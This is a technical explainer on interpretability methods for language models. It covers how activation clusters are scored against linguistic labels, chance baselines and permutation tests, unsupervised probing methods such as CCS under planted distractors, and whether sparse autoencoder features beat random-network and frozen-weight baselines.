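Researchers choose the property a probe tests for in advance, but with clustering they have to work out afterward what the members of each cluster have in common. They usually do this by labelling the same words or sentences for familiar properties, such as part of speech and sentiment, and measuring how well the clusters match the labels. A close match suggests that the method has rediscovered a known property, while a poor match may mean that the cluster reflects a new property or is noise. To interpret either result, researchers need to know how often clusters match labels by chance.

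### From activations to labelled clusters

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, clustered the activations of individual words in BERT. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, automated the comparison with known labels and applied it to seven transformers. The steps are:

1. Run the model on a corpus and store each word's activation at every layer. Both studies took 250,000 sentences of news text.
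2. Cut the data to a size that the clustering can handle. Clustering 200,000 activations of 768 numbers each takes about 400 GB of memory, so Sajjad and colleagues kept 25,000 word types with ten occurrences of each.
3. Cluster each layer separately. Every activation starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters, and stops when 1,000 remain.
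4. Label the same words. For part of speech, semantic type and two kinds of syntactic role, the researchers trained BERT-based taggers on hand-labelled text. For meaning, they looked words up in WordNet, a dictionary organised by sense, and LIWC, a set of word lists from psychology. They also recorded word form, such as capital letters, suffixes and other shared letter sequences.
5. Count a cluster as matching a label if at least 90% of its members carry it.

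Sajjad and colleagues' printed formula for the last step divides by the number of words that carry the label, so a cluster of 20 nouns would score 0.2% in a corpus with 10,000 nouns. In their appendix examples, they divide by the size of the cluster instead, as Dalvi and colleagues do, and the 90% threshold makes sense only with this version.

The taggers are 94.9 to 96.9% accurate, so labelling errors should matter little for large clusters. But a BERT-based tagger may make mistakes that follow BERT's own groupings, which would slightly inflate the match.

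Sentiment belongs to a sentence rather than a word, so *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) counts a cluster as positive if 90% of its tokens come from sentences labelled positive. The word "film" in a favourable review therefore counts as a positive token.

### How the scores differ

Suppose there are $N$ items, and cluster $i$ has $a_i$ members, of which $n_{ij}$ carry label $j$. The alignment of the cluster is the share with its most common label, $\max_j n_{ij} / a_i$. The threshold method reports how many clusters have an alignment of at least 90%. Purity averages the alignments, giving larger clusters more weight:

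$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j n_{ij}.$$

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much the cluster $C$ reveals about the label $L$, relative to the average uncertainty of the two:

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{2\, I(C;L)}{H(C) + H(L)}.$$

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of items. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a label, $A$ the number that share a cluster, and $B$ the number that share a label. If the labels were assigned at random, the expected value of $S$ would be $E = AB/\binom{N}{2}$, and

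$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - E}.$$

The following values are for 1,000 sentences, half positive and half negative:

| Clusters | Purity | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clusters of one sentence | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 100 random clusters of ten | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 100 clusters of ten, each with one sentiment | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 2 clusters, each with one sentiment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

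Unlike purity and NMI, the ARI corrects for chance. If every sentence is its own cluster, purity is perfect and NMI is above zero, even though the clusters contain no information about sentiment. Adjusted mutual information, a variant of NMI, subtracts the value expected by chance.

The ARI has a different weakness. It is almost zero for the hundred clusters that separate sentiment perfectly, because most pairs of positive sentences are in different clusters. Comparing 1,000 clusters with a few dozen parts of speech would have the same problem. The ARI is therefore suitable for testing whether a partition is the same as a known one. Purity or the 90% threshold is better for testing the weaker claim that each cluster is uniform in some known respect, but the researcher has to measure the chance level separately.

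### What matched in BERT and related models

Sajjad and colleagues found these shares of matching clusters, in percent, averaged over layers:

| Model | Any known label | Part of speech, fine tags | Part of speech, merged tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 47.2 | 13 | 42 |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4 | 16 | 43 |
| RoBERTa | 50.1 | 18 | 43 |
| ALBERT | 51.6 | 17 | 42 |
| XLNet | 43.6 | 17 | 39 |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0 | 26 | 53 |
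| XLM-R (multilingual) | 72.4 | 24 | 47 |

The fine tags distinguish six verb forms, for example. Merging the fine tags more than doubles most of the figures, so many clusters contain verbs or nouns in several forms.

Sajjad and colleagues suggest that the multilingual models match more labels because a harder training task makes a model learn more about language. But many of the extra matches are for word form. In XLM-R, 25% of clusters matched a suffix, compared with 1% in cased BERT, and 48% matched some shared letter sequence. Sajjad and colleagues attribute these matches to multilingual models cutting words into smaller pieces. An untrained network would probably also give similar activations to words that share a piece, because that piece would start from the same random vector in each word. Without a random-network baseline, these matches are therefore poor evidence of learning.

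In most of the models, clusters that match letter sequences, WordNet and LIWC are most common in the lower layers, and those that match part of speech and syntax are more common in the higher layers. WordNet and LIWC label words regardless of context, which fits the lower layers because they have mixed in little context. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer and changes less from one layer to the next.

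Of the 1,000 clusters that Dalvi and colleagues examined in the last layer of cased BERT, 297 matched a part of speech, 229 a pattern of capital letters, 96 a semantic type, 39 a WordNet category and 20 a letter sequence. Part-of-speech matches rose from 30% with fine tags to 50% when they merged the tags into nine. The 30% is higher than the 13% in the table because it comes from the last layer alone, while the 13% is an average over all layers. The two studies also selected words differently.

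A cluster that matches one known label can also match another. Sajjad and colleagues found that more than 98% of the clusters that matched capital letters consisted of names. English capitalizes names, so we can't tell from the count alone whether the model groups these words by their form or by what they refer to.

### Clusters that match no label

Between 28% of clusters (in XLM-R) and 56% (in XLNet) matched none of the known labels. Dalvi and colleagues sort such clusters into three kinds:

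- **Combinations of known labels.** One cluster mixes several verb forms, and another contains singular and plural nouns for food and plants. No single label covers 90% of such a cluster, but two or three together do.
- **Interpretable clusters without a label.** One consists of compound words. A reader can see what its members share, but none of the label sets had a category for it.
- **Uninterpretable clusters.** People find no relation between the words. Dalvi and colleagues note that BERT may still have learned one that humans can't recognise.

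To measure how many clusters are combinations of part-of-speech tags, Sajjad and colleagues tested whether several tags together cover 90% of a cluster. In cased BERT, one tag was enough for 13% of clusters, two for another 11% and three for another 14%. In their results, up to three tags explain a majority of clusters only in the two multilingual models, at 60 and 65%. The other five models range from 38 to 45%, which doesn't support their general conclusion that three tags can explain a majority of clusters. Allowing combinations also makes the test much easier to pass, because 48 tags form 17,296 sets of three and a cluster passes if any of them covers 90% of it.

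Dalvi and colleagues showed three annotators a random sample of 279 clusters from BERT's last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. The annotators judged 243 of the clusters (87.1%) meaningful, with an agreement of 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People can therefore interpret much of what automatic labels miss. But a cluster counted as meaningful if its words shared any linguistic relation, and people can often find one in an arbitrary list, so the 87.1% should be compared with the rate for decoy clusters.

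A cluster that matches a label may still capture a distinction that the label doesn't make. BERT had one cluster of decimal numbers used as percentages and another of decimal numbers used for sums of money, and both match the tag "cardinal number". Researchers who treat matched clusters as explained and look for new concepts only among unmatched ones would miss this distinction.

### Models that had already trained on the labels

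Later results look much stronger. Yu and colleagues report that 87% of last-layer clusters in BERT, 83% in RoBERTa and 86% in XLM-R matched a part of speech. For sentiment, the figures were 78% for BERT, 95% for RoBERTa, 94% for XLM-R and 67% for Llama-2-7b-chat.

But Yu and colleagues had first fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R on each task to predict these same labels. A model trained to separate positive from negative reviews will tend to separate them in its last layer, so the high figures are useful as positive controls but aren't evidence of what ordinary language training produces.

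The counts by layer show the effect of fine-tuning. The table gives the number of clusters, out of 400, that matched one sentiment:

| Layer | BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| 6 | 57 | 46 | 60 |
| 9 | 70 | 352 | 89 |
| 10 | 156 | 375 | 349 |
| 12 | 311 | 380 | 375 |

The first seven layers hardly differ from layer 0, which holds the input vectors. Nearly all the sentiment clusters appear in the last few layers.

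Llama-2 was not fine-tuned on these labels, so its 67% is better evidence that a general language model groups text by sentiment. However, Yu and colleagues prompted the model to classify each review and clustered the activations of the prompt's last token, just before the model answers. The clusters may therefore reflect the question. A prompt that did not mention sentiment would be a stricter test. For toxicity, the counts for Llama-2's last layer show that 90 of 200 clusters match, or 45%, although the paper's text gives 83%.

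The Llama-2 results are also a reason to be cautious about small clusters. At layer 0, 399 of the 400 clusters matched one sentiment, but only 30 did at layer 4. If every prompt ends with the same token, all the activations at layer 0 are identical and there is nothing to cluster. The algorithm probably produced 399 clusters of one review each, which match a sentiment automatically, and one cluster with all the rest. This would also explain why only 2.88% of the 13,878 reviews at layer 0, or 399 reviews, were in a cluster whose label agreed with the model's prediction.

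The method can also fail a positive control. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right 84% of the time, but none of its 400 last-layer clusters matched any of the three answers. In RoBERTa, which was right 88% of the time, 82% of clusters matched one. Yu and colleagues suggest that BERT may not have captured the task, but its accuracy shows that it had learned a good deal about the task. A lack of matching clusters is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a property.

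### How often chance produces a match

Suppose two labels are equally common and a cluster of $n$ items forms without any regard to them. The probability that at least 90% of its members share a label is

$$P(n) = 2\sum_{k \ge 0.9n} \binom{n}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n.$$

| Cluster size | Members that must agree | Probability of a chance match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 6.25% (1/16) |
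| 10 | 9 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 18 | 0.04% |

Among 400 random clusters of five words, about 25 would match a sentiment. Sajjad and colleagues warn that many tiny clusters produce high but wrong scores. Their example is a cluster containing only "good" and "great", which would count as a match for "adjective". One standard method for choosing the number of clusters produced many with fewer than five words, and another recommended just ten clusters. They settled on 1,000 after trying values from 200 to 1,600. That choice limits the problem but does not measure how much of it remains.

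With about 250,000 activations in 1,000 clusters, the average cluster has about 250 members, but chance matches are still possible because the members are not independent. For example, a cluster of 50 tokens may consist of five words that occur ten times each. If each word has the same label every time it occurs, the cluster passes whenever the five words agree. The chance of that is 1 in 16, the same as for a cluster of five independent tokens. A cluster's effective size is therefore closer to its number of different words than to its number of tokens.

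Clusters are also more likely to match common labels by chance. In a random cluster of ten items, the chance that at least 90% carry a given label is 0.003% if a quarter of all items carry it, and 1.1% if half do. Merging fine tags into broad ones therefore produces more matches even for random clusters. Testing each cluster against more label sets does too, for the same reason that testing more voxels produced more hits in the dead salmon.

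A second chance problem arises when researchers judge clusters by how much of the variance in the activations they explain. Take a single measurement that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. It has one peak and no groups. Now split it at the mean. The average of the upper half is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and that of the lower half is $-\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the variance between the two averages is

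$$\left(\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\right)^2 = \frac{2}{\pi}\,\sigma^2 \approx 0.64\,\sigma^2.$$

The two "clusters" explain 64% of the variance in data that has no clusters. With many dimensions of equal variance, one split explains far less, because it divides the data along only one dimension. But activations often vary mostly along a few directions. In the emotion study by Khan and colleagues, one direction accounted for more than 99% of the variation among neutral texts. If those activations were normally distributed, a split along that direction would explain about 63% of the total variance.

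### Held-out data, permuted labels and matched noise

Researchers can use **held-out data** to test whether a match holds on new items. They form and name the clusters using one part of the data, assign activations from the rest to those clusters, and measure how many new members have the expected label. A random cluster of five that happened to be all positive will get new members that are about half positive. The new data should contain new words, or the test will only confirm that the same words have the same tags.

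Assigning new words to discovered clusters is difficult. Dalvi and colleagues first assigned each new word to the nearest cluster centre, which worked badly because the clusters have irregular shapes. They then trained a classifier to predict the cluster, and it had a precision of 75% on held-out data. A drop in alignment on new words may therefore come from poor assignment rather than from a meaningless cluster.

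**Permuted labels** measure the chance level directly. The researcher keeps the clusters, shuffles the labels, counts the matching clusters and repeats this many times. If 470 clusters match the real labels and an average of 60 match the shuffled ones, about 60 of the matches need no explanation. The same shuffles can correct purity for chance:

$$\text{adjusted purity} = \frac{\text{purity} - \text{mean purity with shuffled labels}}{1 - \text{mean purity with shuffled labels}}.$$

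This score is 0 on average for random clusters and 1 for perfectly uniform ones. It is 1 for the hundred uniform clusters in the earlier table, whose ARI was only 0.02.

When labels are shuffled to build a baseline, items that share a label for trivial reasons must stay together, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. For parts of speech, each word type should receive all the labels of another word type, and for sentiment, whole sentences should exchange labels. Shuffling the labels of individual tokens would give the ten occurrences of each word unrelated labels and make chance matches look much rarer than they are. Sajjad and colleagues report no shuffled baseline, so it is unclear how many of their matches exceed chance.

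**Covariance-matched noise** tests whether there are separate groups at all. The researcher calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations, finds a matrix $M$ with $MM^\top = \Sigma$, and draws artificial activations

$$\tilde h = \mu + Mz,$$

where the entries of $z$ are independent normal numbers with variance 1. The artificial activations are spread out in the same directions and by the same amounts as the real ones but form a single cloud. The researcher then clusters them in the same way. In one dimension, the noise gives 64%. Two real groups centred at 3 and −3, each with a standard deviation of 1, give 90%, well above the noise.

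Clusters that do no better than the noise may still match a real property. Reviews range from scathing to ecstatic, so sentiment might form a continuous scale in the activations, and splitting it in half would give two clusters that match the sentiment labels well. The comparison with noise would then correctly show no separate groups, even though the permuted labels would correctly show that the split follows sentiment. Activations can also do better than the noise without containing groups, for instance because they have more extreme values than a normal distribution.

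### Using syntax and sentiment as a scale

The number of matched clusters depends on the label set, the threshold and the size of the clusters, so a single figure is hard to judge. Known properties can provide a scale if researchers score them with the same measure as the discovered partition. One such measure is the share of the variance in the activations that a partition $g$ explains:

$$R^2(g) = \frac{\sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \mu \rVert^2},$$

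where group $k$ has $n_k$ members and an average activation of $\mu_k$. The researcher calculates this for the groups defined by part of speech or sentence structure, for those defined by sentiment and for the discovered clusters.

Discovered clusters have two unfair advantages over syntax and sentiment categories. First, there are usually more of them, and even a random partition of $N$ items into $K$ groups explains $(K-1)/(N-1)$ of the variance on average. For 13,878 reviews split into 400 clusters, that is 2.9%. Second, the algorithm chooses clusters that explain a lot of the variance, whereas parts of speech were not chosen to fit BERT's activations. A fair comparison uses about the same number of groups for each partition and calculates the score on held-out activations.

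The researcher then asks what the discovered clusters explain among items that share both syntax and sentiment. Let $k$ be the partition into such groups and $k \times d$ the finer partition that also separates them by discovered cluster. The share of the remaining variance that the discovered clusters explain is

$$\frac{R^2(k \times d) - R^2(k)}{1 - R^2(k)}.$$

In an invented example, syntax explains 6% of the variance on held-out sentences, sentiment explains 4%, and both together explain 9%. A discovered partition explains 7% by itself, more than either known property. But all three together explain 10%, so the partition adds only 1 point, or 1.1% of the variance that syntax and sentiment leave unexplained. The other 6 points it explains overlap with syntax and sentiment.

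This remainder also needs a null baseline, because splitting groups further tends to explain more even when the split is arbitrary. The researcher can shuffle the discovered labels among the items within each group and recalculate. This preserves the relation between the discovered clusters and the known properties but removes any other information in the labels, much as the within-position shuffle did for the reasoning probes. The groups must not be too small, because if crossing dozens of tags with sentiment leaves one item in each group, the known properties will appear to explain everything.

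The two clusters of decimal numbers would probably pass such a test, because their members have the same part of speech and the difference between percentages and money has little to do with sentiment. But "percent" often follows the percentages and "million" the amounts of money, so BERT may simply have mixed the neighbouring word into the activation. The researcher could add the next word to the known properties and see whether the difference remains.

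Syntax and sentiment also serve as positive controls, so at least one of them should score above its shuffled version at the layer being tested.

### Planting a feature to see what the method finds

Researchers can also add a property to the text and test whether the method finds it. The banana and shed experiment in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* applied this test to methods proposed for detecting a model's knowledge.

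For each film review, the experiment makes two texts, one that calls the review positive and one that calls it negative. It takes the activation of each text's last token, standardises the "positive" and "negative" texts separately to remove the average effect of those words, and subtracts one activation from the other. One method splits these differences into two clusters. Another splits them at zero along their main direction of variation. A third, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe without labels to give the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that are confident and add up to 1. Its loss for each pair is

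$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The idea behind CCS is that truth has this structure and few other features do. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that every yes-or-no property of the review has it. Let $h$ be 1 if the review has the property and 0 if not, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. The first term is then $[h - h]^2 = 0$, and the second is 0 because one of the two probabilities is 0. The loss is therefore as low as possible whether $h$ indicates that the review is favourable or that it contains the word "banana". The proof does not show which property a probe will find in practice, so the experiments were necessary.

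The researchers ran every method with 50 random seeds on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added "banana" or "shed" to the prompts, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The two simpler methods separated the prompts by the added word instead, and so did CCS with many of the seeds, often perfectly. A probe trained on sentiment labels still worked well, so the sentiment information was still present.

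The added word was an unusually strong distractor because it came last in the prompt, where the experiment read the activations. A second experiment used a more natural distractor, a sentence in the middle of the prompt saying that someone called Alice thinks the review is positive or negative. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. One such sentence was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but a version of T5 trained to follow instructions showed a clear effect only after several repetitions. Varying the strength of a planted feature in this way shows how prominent a property has to be before a method returns it.

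The paper acknowledges another possible explanation for the second result. The methods may have detected whether Alice's word and the final word matched, rather than a representation of anyone's opinion. A third experiment made the opinion implicit by explaining in the prompt that Alice is an anti-capitalist who gives a wrong answer whenever a text is about a company. Almost half the CCS probes then predicted her answers about companies, while the simpler methods mostly remained correct.

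Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, replied with a remedy and an explanation of why subtraction does not remove the planted word. Both texts in a pair contain the same word, so its direct effect cancels. But the word may change how the model represents "positive" and "negative". Suppose the difference between the two texts is $u_b$ with "banana" and $u_s$ with "shed", leaving sentiment aside. Standardising subtracts the average, $(u_b + u_s)/2$, which leaves

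$$\frac{u_b - u_s}{2} \ \text{with "banana"} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{u_b - u_s}{2} \ \text{with "shed"}.$$

If this remainder is larger than the effect of sentiment, an unsupervised method will find the word.

Their remedy is to standardise within clusters. They average the two activations in each pair, cluster the averages and standardise each cluster separately, which removes $u_b$ from one cluster and $u_s$ from the other. The averages should not reveal which answer is correct, because every pair contains both answers. With random added words, the accuracy on sentiment for the model Mistral-7B was:

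| Method | Usual standardisation | Within clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Main direction of variation | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |

A probe trained on the labels reached 0.94, so the remedy recovers much but not all of the loss. Laurito and colleagues say that the remedy can't separate what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing. They also could not reproduce the result of the anti-capitalist Alice experiment on three models, because CCS was highly accurate on them even without the remedy. The result may therefore be specific to certain models or prompts.

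*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) planted several features in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Sycophancy, or agreement with the user, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, a punctuation feature lowered it by less than 5 points and a grammatical tense feature by less than 2. The paper suggests that sycophancy has a larger effect because it is more prominent in the model. Standardising within clusters did not change the paper's conclusions, though it did not test this remedy on all its datasets. These losses are far smaller than the drop to chance accuracy in the banana and shed experiment, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the planted feature.

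Unsupervised methods can also miss simple features. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, then asked a model to judge which was better without giving it any labels. The method did no better than random guessing, although a search for one word would have solved the task. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, unsupervised methods applied to T5-11B were near chance on a topic classification task, while a probe trained on the labels succeeded. The activations therefore contained the answer in a form that the unsupervised methods did not find.

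## Do sparse autoencoder features beat random baselines?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes each activation as a sum of several latents, whereas clustering puts it in one group. This suits text better, since a sentence can be favourable, sarcastic and about a film all at once. But an SAE returns thousands of latents from any set of activations, and many will look meaningful. To find out how much of this apparent meaning comes from learning, researchers randomize either the network or part of the SAE and measure how far the usual scores fall.

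### How an SAE works and how researchers score it

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list $z$ of latent values, most of them zero. The decoder turns the list back into an approximation of the activation:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j.$$

The encoder therefore determines when latent $j$ is active, and the decoder direction $d_j$ determines what the latent adds to the activation. The function $\sigma$ keeps the list sparse. In the oldest design, ReLU, it sets negative values to zero, and training minimises

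$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j\right],$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents. Newer designs control the number more directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each token, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

The case for SAEs rests on the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. If that is right, the decoder directions might match the network's own features. Nobody has a list of those features for a language model, so researchers rely on four indirect scores:

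1. Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations. It is $1 - \mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 / \mathbb{E}\lVert h - \mathbb{E}[h]\rVert^2$, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always returning the average activation.
2. Automated interpretability measures how well a short description predicts when a latent is active. One language model writes the description from texts that activate the latent, and a second uses it to pick out activating texts from a mixed set.
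3. Sparse probing measures whether single latents correspond to known concepts. The researcher picks the latent whose average value differs most between, say, favourable and unfavourable reviews, and trains a probe on that latent alone.
4. Causal editing, in a benchmark called RAVEL, measures whether latents can change one fact without disturbing others. The researcher copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speak French. The score averages the success of the change and the preservation of everything else.

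### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each model. The first version was the model before its first training step. In the second, they redrew every weight from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix. In the third, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings.

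They added a control that should fail, which used the trained model but replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise, so that two occurrences of "dog" had unrelated vectors. They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored their descriptions by AUROC.

The noise control scored near chance, as expected. The randomised networks often scored about as well as the trained one, especially among the larger models, but they scored lower in the smallest models, such as Pythia-70M. Their explained variance was also closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's.

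The descriptions of the random networks' latents can be correct. A random network produces similar activations for every occurrence of the word "serendipity", so an SAE can assign a latent to it, and "the word serendipity" is a perfect description of that latent. The score measures how well a description fits, so simple latents, which are easy to describe, can score well even in a random network.

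Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ moves information to new directions, as it did for linear probes, but preserves sparse structure. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of features, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Then $Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$, which has the same sparse coefficients $z$. Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through small random networks and found that the outputs looked fairly sparse even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Random networks may therefore both preserve sparse structure and create it. The experiments do not show which effect matters more in transformers.

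### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the two kinds of latent to differ in complexity, and they measured this with token entropy. Let $\pi(v)$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, over the texts that activate the latent most. Then

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v).$$

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$, or about 2.08 with natural logarithms.

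| Network | Description score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises with depth |
| Random weights | Often about as high | Low, with no comparable rise |
| Trained, with noise as input | Near chance | High throughout |

Only the trained network's later layers have latents that respond to many different tokens (high entropy) and still have accurate descriptions. Neither measure alone identifies these layers, because the noise control also has high entropy. Entropy is also only a rough guide to complexity. A latent that responds to "bank" only when the word means a financial institution has an entropy of 0, even though the network has to use context to produce it.

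Heap and colleagues cite earlier experiments that did separate trained from random networks. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, which fits the lower scores of random networks among the smallest Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because words are both rare and meaningful before any network processes them, whereas a chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Chess concepts also depend on the positions of several pieces, which a network has to work out from the moves, so a random network has less to pass on.

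The result from Heap and colleagues means that an average description score is evidence of learning only if a random network scores lower. The Monte Carlo test described earlier could make this comparison formal. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

### A test with known features

Nobody knows a language model's true features, but researchers can build artificial data from features they choose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data.

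The recovery score for each true feature is the cosine similarity between that feature and the closest decoder direction. With no learning, the score would be about 0.35 rather than 0, because that is the cosine of the best match among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions.

In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, which shows that the task was solvable. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design that nests smaller SAEs inside larger ones) recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

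In the other version, a few features were common and most were rare, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three each recovered only 7 to 9%.

An SAE can miss nine features in ten and still rebuild the activations fairly well, partly because some features occur much more often than others. Korznikov and colleagues drew each feature's probability of being active between $10^{-5.5}$ and $10^{-1.2}$, evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. The SAEs recovered almost only common features. Explained variance weights each feature in proportion to its frequency, while the recovery rate counts every feature once. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though,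 because TopK recovered about five times as many features as the other SAEs without explaining more variance.

The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real ones, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with related features. With 20 active latents, TopK had an average recovery score of 0.64. The others scored between 0.31 and 0.44 while explaining 77 to 84% of the variance.

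Despite these failures, a trained decoder can still be better than a random one. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested a slower algorithm for finding features, starting it from either a trained TopK decoder or random directions. Agreement with the true features, where 1 is perfect, began at 0.87 with the trained decoder and 0.30 with random directions. The algorithm reached 0.94 within 5 rounds from the trained decoder but needed about 50 from random directions.

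### Freezing part of the SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead:

| Baseline | Encoder | Decoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Learned | Random and fixed |
| Frozen encoder | Random and fixed, except for the activation thresholds | Learned |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Learned | Random at first, then free to move as long as the cosine with the start stays at or above 0.8 |

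They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents, on layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama:

| Model and SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
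| Gemma, soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Gemma, frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Gemma, frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Llama, fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Llama, soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Llama, frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Llama, frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

In automated interpretability on Gemma, descriptions averaged 0.90 accuracy for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

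### Do the baselines match trained SAEs?

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90 for the SAEs), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieved all three scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which reached only 0.55 on editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which reached only 0.66 on probing.

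The fully frozen baselines also reconstruct activations much less accurately than trained SAEs. For JumpReLU on Gemma, the frozen decoder explained 0.58 of the variance and the frozen encoder 0.60, against 0.85 for the trained SAE. The frozen decoder still used some information from the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to vary in the same way as real activations. When the directions were drawn uniformly at random instead, the variance explained by the BatchTopK version fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

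The gaps on the other scores are larger than they look, because the scores do not start at zero. Guessing gives 0.5 on probing. An SAE that changes nothing should also score about 0.5 on editing, because it fails to make the intended change but preserves every other fact. As expected, one Llama baseline scored 0.485 on editing even though its training had collapsed, leaving an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.500. The fully trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527, so on Llama the editing test barely separates a working SAE from a broken one.

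On Gemma, the frozen decoder retains 87% of the trained SAE's margin above 0.5 in probing, but only 25% in editing. The frozen encoder retains 62% in probing and 64% in editing.

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to matching the trained SAE, but it is only partly random. A direction of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction $u$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,v,$$

where $v$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $u$. Training can choose $v$ freely. That leaves a component of length 0.6, or 36% of the squared length, free to learn. If $v$ points along a real feature, the latent has a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09.

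Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't have found the model's features, because the chance that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. This calculation rules out a latent that points exactly along a given feature, but not one with a cosine similarity of 0.6, which is enough to carry information about the feature.

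They also varied the limit for BatchTopK on Gemma. The first row below adds the fully frozen decoder with directions drawn in the same way:

| Lowest cosine allowed | Squared length free to learn | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
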